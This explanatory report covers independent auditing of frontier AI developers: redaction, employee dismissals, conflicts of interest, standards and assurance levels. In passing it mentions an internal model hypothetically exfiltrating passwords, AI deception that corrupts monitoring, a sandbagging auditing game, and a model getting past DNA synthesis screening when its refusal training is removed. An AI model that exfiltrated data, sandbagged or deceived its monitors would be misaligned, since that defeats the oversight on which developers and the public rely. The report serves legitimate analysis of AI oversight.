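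Take the earlier example in which 10% of models had a serious defect, the auditor caught 80% of those and the developer suppressed half of what she caught, so that a clean report left a 6.6% chance of a defect. Now suppose she attaches a warning whenever the developer removes something important. The developer also removes important material for innocent reasons, such as trade secrets, from a share $f$ of the reports in which she found no defect. When a report contains no adverse finding but carries a warning, the chance of a defect is

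$$\frac{0.10\,(0.4+0.2f)}{0.10\,(0.4+0.2f)+0.90\times 0.95f}$$

where 0.4 is the share of defects she found and the developer suppressed, and 0.2 is the share she missed. If innocent removals are rare, with $f$ at 10%, the chance is about 33%, and a reader should be worried. At 50% it is about 10%, the same as before anyone audited the model. Clean reports without a warning leave a 2.3% chance in both cases, as good as if the developer had suppressed nothing.

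Warnings are therefore most useful when developers redact sparingly and providers flag only what matters. METR's Frontier Risk Report roughly follows this approach. It opens by stating that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions is missing. The weakness is that METR decides what counts as important, and it depends on the companies' goodwill for its next project. METR set what it called a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and didn't mark the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

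Meta-transparency also doesn't cover what a provider chooses to leave out. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor might have cut them anyway, but METR lists these omissions as one effect of its need for good relationships. Companies could also leave without explanation, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while.

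A provider can reveal confidential information just by disclosing what it was not allowed to see. METR's confidentiality policy cautions staff that even confirming they *don't* have access to something reveals information. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused it the records of a particular training method, competitors would learn that OpenAI uses the method. OpenAI would reasonably want a vaguer description, but if the description is too vague, readers can't tell whether the refusal mattered. This is less of a problem when the provider has read the complete text, as METR did with Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, because the provider can then tell readers whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

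### The October dismissals

Contracts bind the provider, but its information often comes from the developer's employees, who can lose their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI reports the different reasons the three say they were given.

Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their open letter,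 the three researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang's case didn't concern evaluators. She says the only reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

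OpenAI says an investigation found that all three fired employees had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Korbak believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The three denied rumours inside the company that they had tipped off The Information about that problem.

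Neither side's public statements establish what information was shared, who received it or whether it did any harm. METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document he shouldn't have, and a company can enforce a real rule mainly against its critics. To find out whether OpenAI enforced its rule selectively, an investigator would need to know how it treated other employees who broke the same rule. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers, though he accepts that OpenAI may have legal and practical reasons for not explaining itself.

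Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI signed another agreement with METR, although for less than METR had proposed.

They also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Current staff have said little publicly, which could be due to fear, loyalty or legal advice. Understanding AI points out that employees can't take OpenAI's explanation at face value, because a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it. This is a problem for an assessor whether or not OpenAI retaliated. The engineer who knows about the switched-off monitor has to judge her risk without knowing what her colleagues did wrong, and she can avoid that risk by not mentioning the monitor.

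The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, so that nobody has to guess. Apollo's approved list partly does this, since employees on it know they may talk to Apollo's team. They would be safer if OpenAI also told them what they may discuss and included in that rule its assurance that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

### What boards and regulators can see

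Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation is the nonprofit that appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk. It can therefore read and act on the findings about internal-only models, which the public won't see. But the committee is part of the organisation that oversees OpenAI, and it has no duty to tell the public what it read or how it responded.

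A regulator would be a more independent reader. Reports are usually redacted because competitors might read them, and that reason is much weaker when the reader is an official who must keep trade secrets confidential. Officials could therefore receive the raw reasoning, the results for unreleased models and the reasons for each redaction, while the public receives only summaries.

The contract terms OpenAI has published don't give providers a general right to send this material to regulators. One excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order, but the provider must try to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A subpoena would probably satisfy that clause, but an informal request from an official would not. These excerpts are from 2025, and the November 2026 agreements may contain other exceptions.

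Providers can still speak to government about what they are free to publish. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*.

### If a provider finds an imminent danger

If an assessor at OpenAI discovers that an internal model is copying passwords to an outside server, she should tell OpenAI at once. Usually that will be enough, because the company can shut the model down faster than anyone else. If her contact does nothing and she works for Transluce, she can go to OpenAI's executives and, if necessary, directly to the Safety and Security Committee. But she can't publish anything about an internal-only model.

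It is unclear whether she may call the authorities without permission. The published excerpts have an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but none for disclosures that she thinks are urgent. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who reported a crime or prevented serious harm. But a small nonprofit that relied on this would be taking a legal risk, and it could lose its access to the developer even if it won the case.

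The assessor probably has no duty to report either. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, puts that duty on developers. It gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A danger she finds in a test may not count as an incident yet. The law also gives the public a way to report incidents, but doesn't clearly release a provider from its contract. Its whistleblower protections are for a developer's own employees who work on these risks, and don't clearly extend to outside assessors.

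In the United States, a financial auditor who finds a serious illegal act by a client must tell the client's management and audit committee. If they don't deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board, which then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send that report to the commission. An AI developer and a provider could put a similar clause in their contract without waiting for a law. It would name an authority, set a deadline in hours, and state that a report made in good faith doesn't breach the contract.

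## Who pays, and does payment bend the findings?

Even if a contract lets an assessor report a danger, she may soften her report if the developer pays her or decides whether she can come back. Most arguments about this in AI rest on analogies with other industries. The best evidence comes from an experiment in western India, where economists changed who hired and paid the pollution auditors at some factories but not others.

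### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court allowed each audit team at most 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

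*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt despite these safeguards. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

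The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years. The rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
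- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

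In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either. Taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only about 21,000, so honest work was typically no more profitable than an invented report had been.

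The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor known as lenient would still win business if assignment weren't random. The 29% figure may also be slightly off for the whole group, because the researchers chose some of the plants they back-checked under the old rules specifically for having auditors who also worked under the new ones.

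### Which parts carry over to AI?

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI, since a fund could pay an AI evaluator in much the same way. Random assignment is harder because dozens of firms in Gujarat could do the same work, while only two or three teams may be able to do a particular interpretability audit. A random draw between two teams would still stop the developer from choosing the more lenient one. But assigning an auditor achieves nothing if the developer can refuse the auditor access, whereas plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit.

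Repeating an AI test is easier than repeating a pollution reading in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas a saved checkpoint stays the same, so a second team can test exactly what the first one tested. The difficulty is that there are so few AI audits. Suppose a back-check always exposes a false report and each audit has a 20% chance of getting one. A dishonest team that audits 15 plants a year escapes detection with probability

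$$0.8^{15} \approx 3.5\%$$

but an AI evaluator that does four audits a year escapes with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. To deter her equally, someone would have to check about 57% of her audits.

Paying for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal from 2012 in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. The auditing games already work this way. A fund could mix some models with planted faults and some harmless ones into those it sends to providers, and pay a bonus for telling the two apart. The bonus would reward skill at finding planted faults, which may differ from skill at finding real ones.

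An AI evaluator under pressure is also more likely to avoid an awkward question or phrase a finding gently than to make up a number. A back-check that repeated her tests would miss both, so the second team would have to choose its own questions.

### Bond ratings and Enron

In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warned that AI auditing could repeat a mistake made with credit ratings, which investors use to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

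Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every rating agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each independently have a 20% chance of overrating a mediocre bond by mistake. A seller who can see all three ratings and publish only the best has a $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, chance of getting an inflated one. A developer could do the same with three AI evaluators if it could block the reports it disliked. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge up front, which presumably made their income depend less on whether the seller liked the result.

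Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that compared ratings directly. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

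Neither study was a randomised experiment, so other differences between the teams or agencies could have contributed. But a difference in methods alone would hardly explain why the gap between the two agencies grew with the money at stake. This is fairly good evidence that fees affected the ratings, though weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

The evidence from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, is weaker still. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That is plausible, but Andersen would also have lost its audit fees if Enron had dismissed it, so we can't separate the effect of the consulting fees from that of the audit fees. Koivula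 and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards management, but they don't say how large it is.

An auditor can be biased without being corrupt. Psychological research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. A biased AI evaluator might therefore believe that her report is fair.

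### Anthropic pays Faculty

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay Accenture's subsidiary Faculty directly for embedded work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this was partly because no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes another reason, the "importance and urgency of this work". Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators until there are pooled or government funds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

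Faculty's fee is only part of the conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies use the models that Faculty evaluates, and a damning report could hurt that business.

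Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose the fee, though Faculty might find it harder. The wider partnership is probably worth more to Accenture than the evaluation work.

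Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and it can evaluate other developers' models too. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but it still profits when businesses trust AI enough to buy more of it.

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". In an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, they said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail that test. The researchers ruled out payment that depends on the findings, but not fees in general.

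Anthropic also gives more freedom to METR, which accepts no pay for risk assessments. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from Reuters, reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish without approval and publicly question any redactions Anthropic makes. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access and publication rights for now. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times before, which may explain the difference better than payment does.

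If METR and Faculty answered the same question about the same checkpoint with the same access, readers could compare an unpaid evaluator with a paid one, much as Strobl and Xia compared the two rating agencies. A single disagreement might only reflect a difference in skill, but if Faculty were consistently more lenient, its fee and Accenture's other business would be obvious possible explanations.

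Other evaluators think developers should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. The Gujarat experiment partly supports this, since auditors can't do proper work for less than it costs. It also suggests that a fee does less harm if the client can't choose who receives it or set the amount.

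### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Paying for a test can create a conflict of interest even if the evaluator runs it honestly. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

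Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying, and the news caused an outcry in January 2025. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that the institute should have been more transparent, but said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. Epoch was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, to check the result.

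The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model differed from the one in the announcement, and the two tests used different computing budgets and problem sets, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But readers in December couldn't allow for that possibility, because they didn't know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by letting Epoch disclose the funding from the start and keep the solutions to itself.

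In 2024, Anthropic also offered to fund outside developers of evaluations. The Stack reported that after a pilot of a few weeks, Anthropic would either expand a project or sign a letter of intent to buy the result. The developers could share or sell their tests to others, which is better than writing them for one company in secret. But Anthropic would choose which tests to fund, so anyone who wanted to measure something it found unimportant or embarrassing would need another funder.

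### Paid in computing time and invitations

An evaluator that refuses fees can still need things that only a developer can provide. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Several developers give METR access to models and let it use them for free.

A developer that provides an auditor's computing for free can limit how much testing gets done, even though free computing seems less corrupting than a fee because the auditor doesn't profit from it. If the developer pays for 1,000 test conversations rather than 10,000, a clean result rules out only misconduct rates above about 3 in 1,000, instead of 3 in 10,000. Agreeing on the computing budget before the work starts would stop the developer from cutting it when the results look bad.

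Access to the next model may matter more than payment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being cautious, hoping developers will invite them back. She wondered what they avoid saying as a result. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted similar worries.

Anthropic's system for outside evaluators shows how access can become a reward. Evaluators at the first of its three levels do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those at the second and third see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

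Starting a new evaluator on a small job is sensible. But SecureBio's staff know that Anthropic will decide whether to expand their access after seeing what they concluded about its report. Anthropic could reduce the pressure on them by promising in advance to expand access if the review meets certain standards of security and competence, whatever it concludes.

SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The same is true of any evaluator a developer invites voluntarily, however the evaluator is funded.

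### Shares, jobs and friendships

Many people with the skills to evaluate frontier models used to work for the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these people often can't sell their shares for some time. Suppose an evaluator still owns $2 million of stock in her former employer. If a damning report would lower the share price by 5%, publishing it would cost her $100,000. Anthropic's rule against holding equity would remove this conflict if it covered individual staff as well as organisations.

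An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who later join companies they oversaw. People who move from developers to evaluators bring useful knowledge, but they may be lenient towards old colleagues or unusually hard on them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, who worked as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and at the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy before he co-founded the evaluator Guidelight. Goodfire has also hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

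Friendships can matter even if no money or job is involved. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant would normally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. Changing who pays METR wouldn't affect these ties, though METR could keep staff who have them off the relevant assessments.

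### Auditing one's own repairs

AI providers can also mix auditing and consulting, as Andersen did. A provider that helps a developer debug its training, as Goodfire is to do for OpenAI, would be a poor choice to certify that the training went well.

A provider that both audits a model and sells repairs might be too harsh before the repairs and too lenient afterwards. If it sells a method for reducing deception, it gains by finding deception in the client's model, and after applying the method, it gains by reporting that the method succeeded. This bias is harder for an outside reader to correct for than a constant one, because its direction depends on when the provider writes the report. The safest arrangement is for one provider to do the repairs and another to check them.

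### Do reputation and donations keep evaluators honest?

The usual reply to these worries is that an evaluator depends almost entirely on its credibility. If people catch it slanting one report, they will doubt all the others, and its donors and staff may leave. Donations also let it risk offending a developer.

This works if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose that pleasing a developer is worth $g$ to an evaluator, that it would lose $L$ in future funding if anyone found out, and that the chance of this is $q$. Shading the report pays when

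$$g > qL$$

Suppose an evaluator would lose $50 million if it were caught slanting its findings in the developer's favor, and the goodwill it gained by slanting them is worth $500,000. Slanting them is then profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 1%. Outsiders usually can't see the evidence behind an AI assessment, so the chance could be that low, especially if the evaluator only leaves something out.

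The value of a reputation for honesty also depends on what an auditor's funders want. In Gujarat the customers wanted lenient auditors, so a reputation for honesty could lose an auditor business. An AI evaluator that relies on donors who want the truth has a better incentive, although it still needs access from the developers. METR's experience is some evidence that this arrangement can work. It published its critical review of Anthropic's report on automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't punish every unfavourable finding, but it doesn't show how METR would have behaved with no relationship to protect.

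A foundation that fears AI could kill everyone may be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones, while a donor with money in AI companies may prefer reassuring ones. METR lists a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. This makes METR less dependent on any single donor, but it helps less if many donors share the same opinions about AI.

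Bak-Coleman thinks routing a billionaire's money to an evaluator through a nonprofit doesn't remove the billionaire's influence. He traces how investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and compares this to oil companies' investors paying for the groups that check oil companies. Other critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

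Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they changed any finding. He says part of his concern is whether the public will see the evaluators as legitimate. That is a reasonable standard for assurance, which has to convince people who don't already trust the developer. METR uses a similar test for its staff, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. But METR applies this test itself, and people outside the small AI safety community might answer differently.

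### Which remedy removes which conflict?

| Remedy | Conflict it removes | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Fees paid directly by the developer | The need for access; the funders' own interests | Part of the Gujarat package |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to choose and rehire its auditor | The developer's power to refuse entry | Part of the Gujarat package |
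| Back-checks | The chance to hide false or careless results | Gentle wording and awkward questions nobody asked | Part of the Gujarat package |
| Revenue caps | Dependence on one client's fees | Dependence on access, donors and free computing | Indirect, from Strobl and Xia's comparison of rating agencies |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of moving straight to a job at the developer | Friendships and existing shareholdings | Mostly an argument from how regulators behave |
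| Bans on consulting for audit clients | Fear of losing other business; auditing one's own repairs | The audit fee | Enron, which is a single case |
| Disclosure | None, but readers can allow for the conflict | All of them | FrontierMath shows what late disclosure can cost |

Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would address the first two conflicts together. Each leading developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. The fund, not the developers, would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

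The fund's governance would matter as much as its budget. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund and an independent nonprofit could run it. The forum's members are the developers, so the nonprofit would need to choose assessors without their involvement. The Gujarat researchers had a simpler job because they raised the money themselves and the plants could not withdraw it.

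Capping the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one client doesn't suit such a small market. Under a 15% cap, an evaluator would need at least seven clients, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A large consulting firm like Accenture could easily meet the cap, but a specialist would have to find other work or donations. The rule might therefore favour the firms with the most commercial business to protect.

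Another popular proposal is to limit how long an auditor can stay with a client, and Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate between developers. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant when 29% of audits contained false passes, so rotation isn't enough if plants still choose and pay the replacements. After Enron, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. In AI, rotation would also waste much of what an assessor had learned about a developer's systems.

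US law restricts the consulting that a financial auditor can sell to an audit client. AI providers could easily adopt the same rule in their contracts. Goodfire could continue to repair OpenAI's models if someone else audited the repairs. Accenture would have a harder choice, because its work with Claude extends far beyond Faculty's team. Cooling-off periods would be a serious burden in a field with so few specialists, but a short one could at least prevent an assessor from negotiating for a job while writing her report.

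Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can start immediately. Their disclosures would be more useful if they listed free computing, staff shareholdings and recent job offers as well as fees. But readers would still have to guess how much a conflict affected the report, and disclosure doesn't protect an evaluator whose client disliked the findings.

Back-checks could begin without a common fund. Signatories of the researchers' letter have suggested that developers give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety employees have. If two groups with different funders examined the same model, each would have to consider what the other might publish. They should still work separately and choose some of their own questions.

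Developers could still put pressure on assessors paid from a voluntary fund by threatening to stop contributing. If four companies contributed equally and one withdrew after a bad report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, and the assessors would know this in advance. Companies could reduce the threat by paying several years' contributions up front. A compulsory levy would remove it, provided developers also had to give access to the assessors it paid for.

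## Who decides what counts as an adequate auditor or audit?

Before a levy can pay assessors or a law can make developers admit them, someone has to decide who qualifies and what they must do. In 2026 developers and evaluators mostly settled this between themselves, one contract at a time. Evaluators told NPR that there were no standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. Evaluators, academics and legislators have proposed rules, but few bind developers.

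### A standard written by evaluators

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation. It covers access to the model, pay that depends on the results, and the recusal of evaluators with conflicts of interest (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it applies each part.

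SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why an evaluator needs both versions. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused. A version without refusal training usually got past one commercial system, though by a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient. Testing only the launch version would not have shown what the model could do if a user got round its refusals.

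To stay independent, SecureBio chooses its own methods, writes its own conclusions and never takes money that depends on the results, although it sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. A developer sees the report before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but can't have a finding removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also says whether any redactions affect its conclusions. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, it reported that the model had refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

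AEF-1 says that an evaluator often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four, NPR reports. SecureBio disclosed this, so readers know to give its results less weight, but it couldn't use the standard to get the other 16 days because AEF-1 binds the evaluators who adopt it, not the developers who control access.

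The standard also sets conditions for a test but no pass mark. Two evaluators could comply with it and still disagree about whether a model that refuses 66% of dangerous prompts is fit to release.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging AI developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The signatories also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. They included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

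Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial independence that month. But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much confidence a particular audit deserves, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

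| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What she should catch | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Questions and answers with several versions of one system, filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
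| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in whatever she didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
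| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, site inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

The levels are meant to guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about what she examined. For example, she might correctly find that a developer controls its public chatbot well, while an internal model with wider permissions works on the company's code without monitoring. Or the developer might connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after she leaves. At AAL-1, her conclusion covers only the system she tested and the weeks in which she tested it.

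At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. She repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use, but she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she mostly drops that assumption, and someone other than the developer has to pay her. AAL-4 is for situations in which the reader of the audit trusts nobody, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

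In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by the middle of the year and, if heavy investment began soon, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. By November, some engagements had reached AAL-2 in part. Apollo Research's four-month engagement at OpenAI, which includes training data and staff conversations, is long and deep enough for AAL-2 in several respects, but Apollo is checking four specific claims rather than the company's safety practices in general. METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. Neither arrangement gives the assessor the authority to investigate anything it chooses, which AAL-3 requires.

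Nobody has yet shown that an auditor at a higher level catches more problems. The human auditors in the sandbagging game had deep access and still misjudged three models out of five. The levels measure how much an auditor was able to do, but readers also need to know the error rates of the methods. Many of the paper's 45 or so co-authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

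Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" so that auditors don't assess themselves. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. A nonprofit would write the standards, the government would approve them, and the nonprofit could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

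Some official standards already exist, but they don't cover audits of the models themselves. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists ISO/IEC 42006 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This standard sets out the competence required of people who audit AI management systems, meaning an organisation's procedures for handling AI. Such an auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for finding dangerous abilities without being able to tell whether it works. The ITU also warns that a patchwork of unofficial frameworks lets firms choose the one that suits them. According to AISI, a network of government AI institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

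### Licensing the verifiers

Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted a different approach, in which the state recognises private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers' systems. California adopted a version of this in September 2026 in a law called SB 813. Officials decide which bodies qualify, but the developer chooses which of them to hire.

In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says he would build accreditation first because clients can't tell which auditors are competent. Fathom compares accreditation to the UL safety mark on a toaster, which a shopper can trust without understanding electrical testing.

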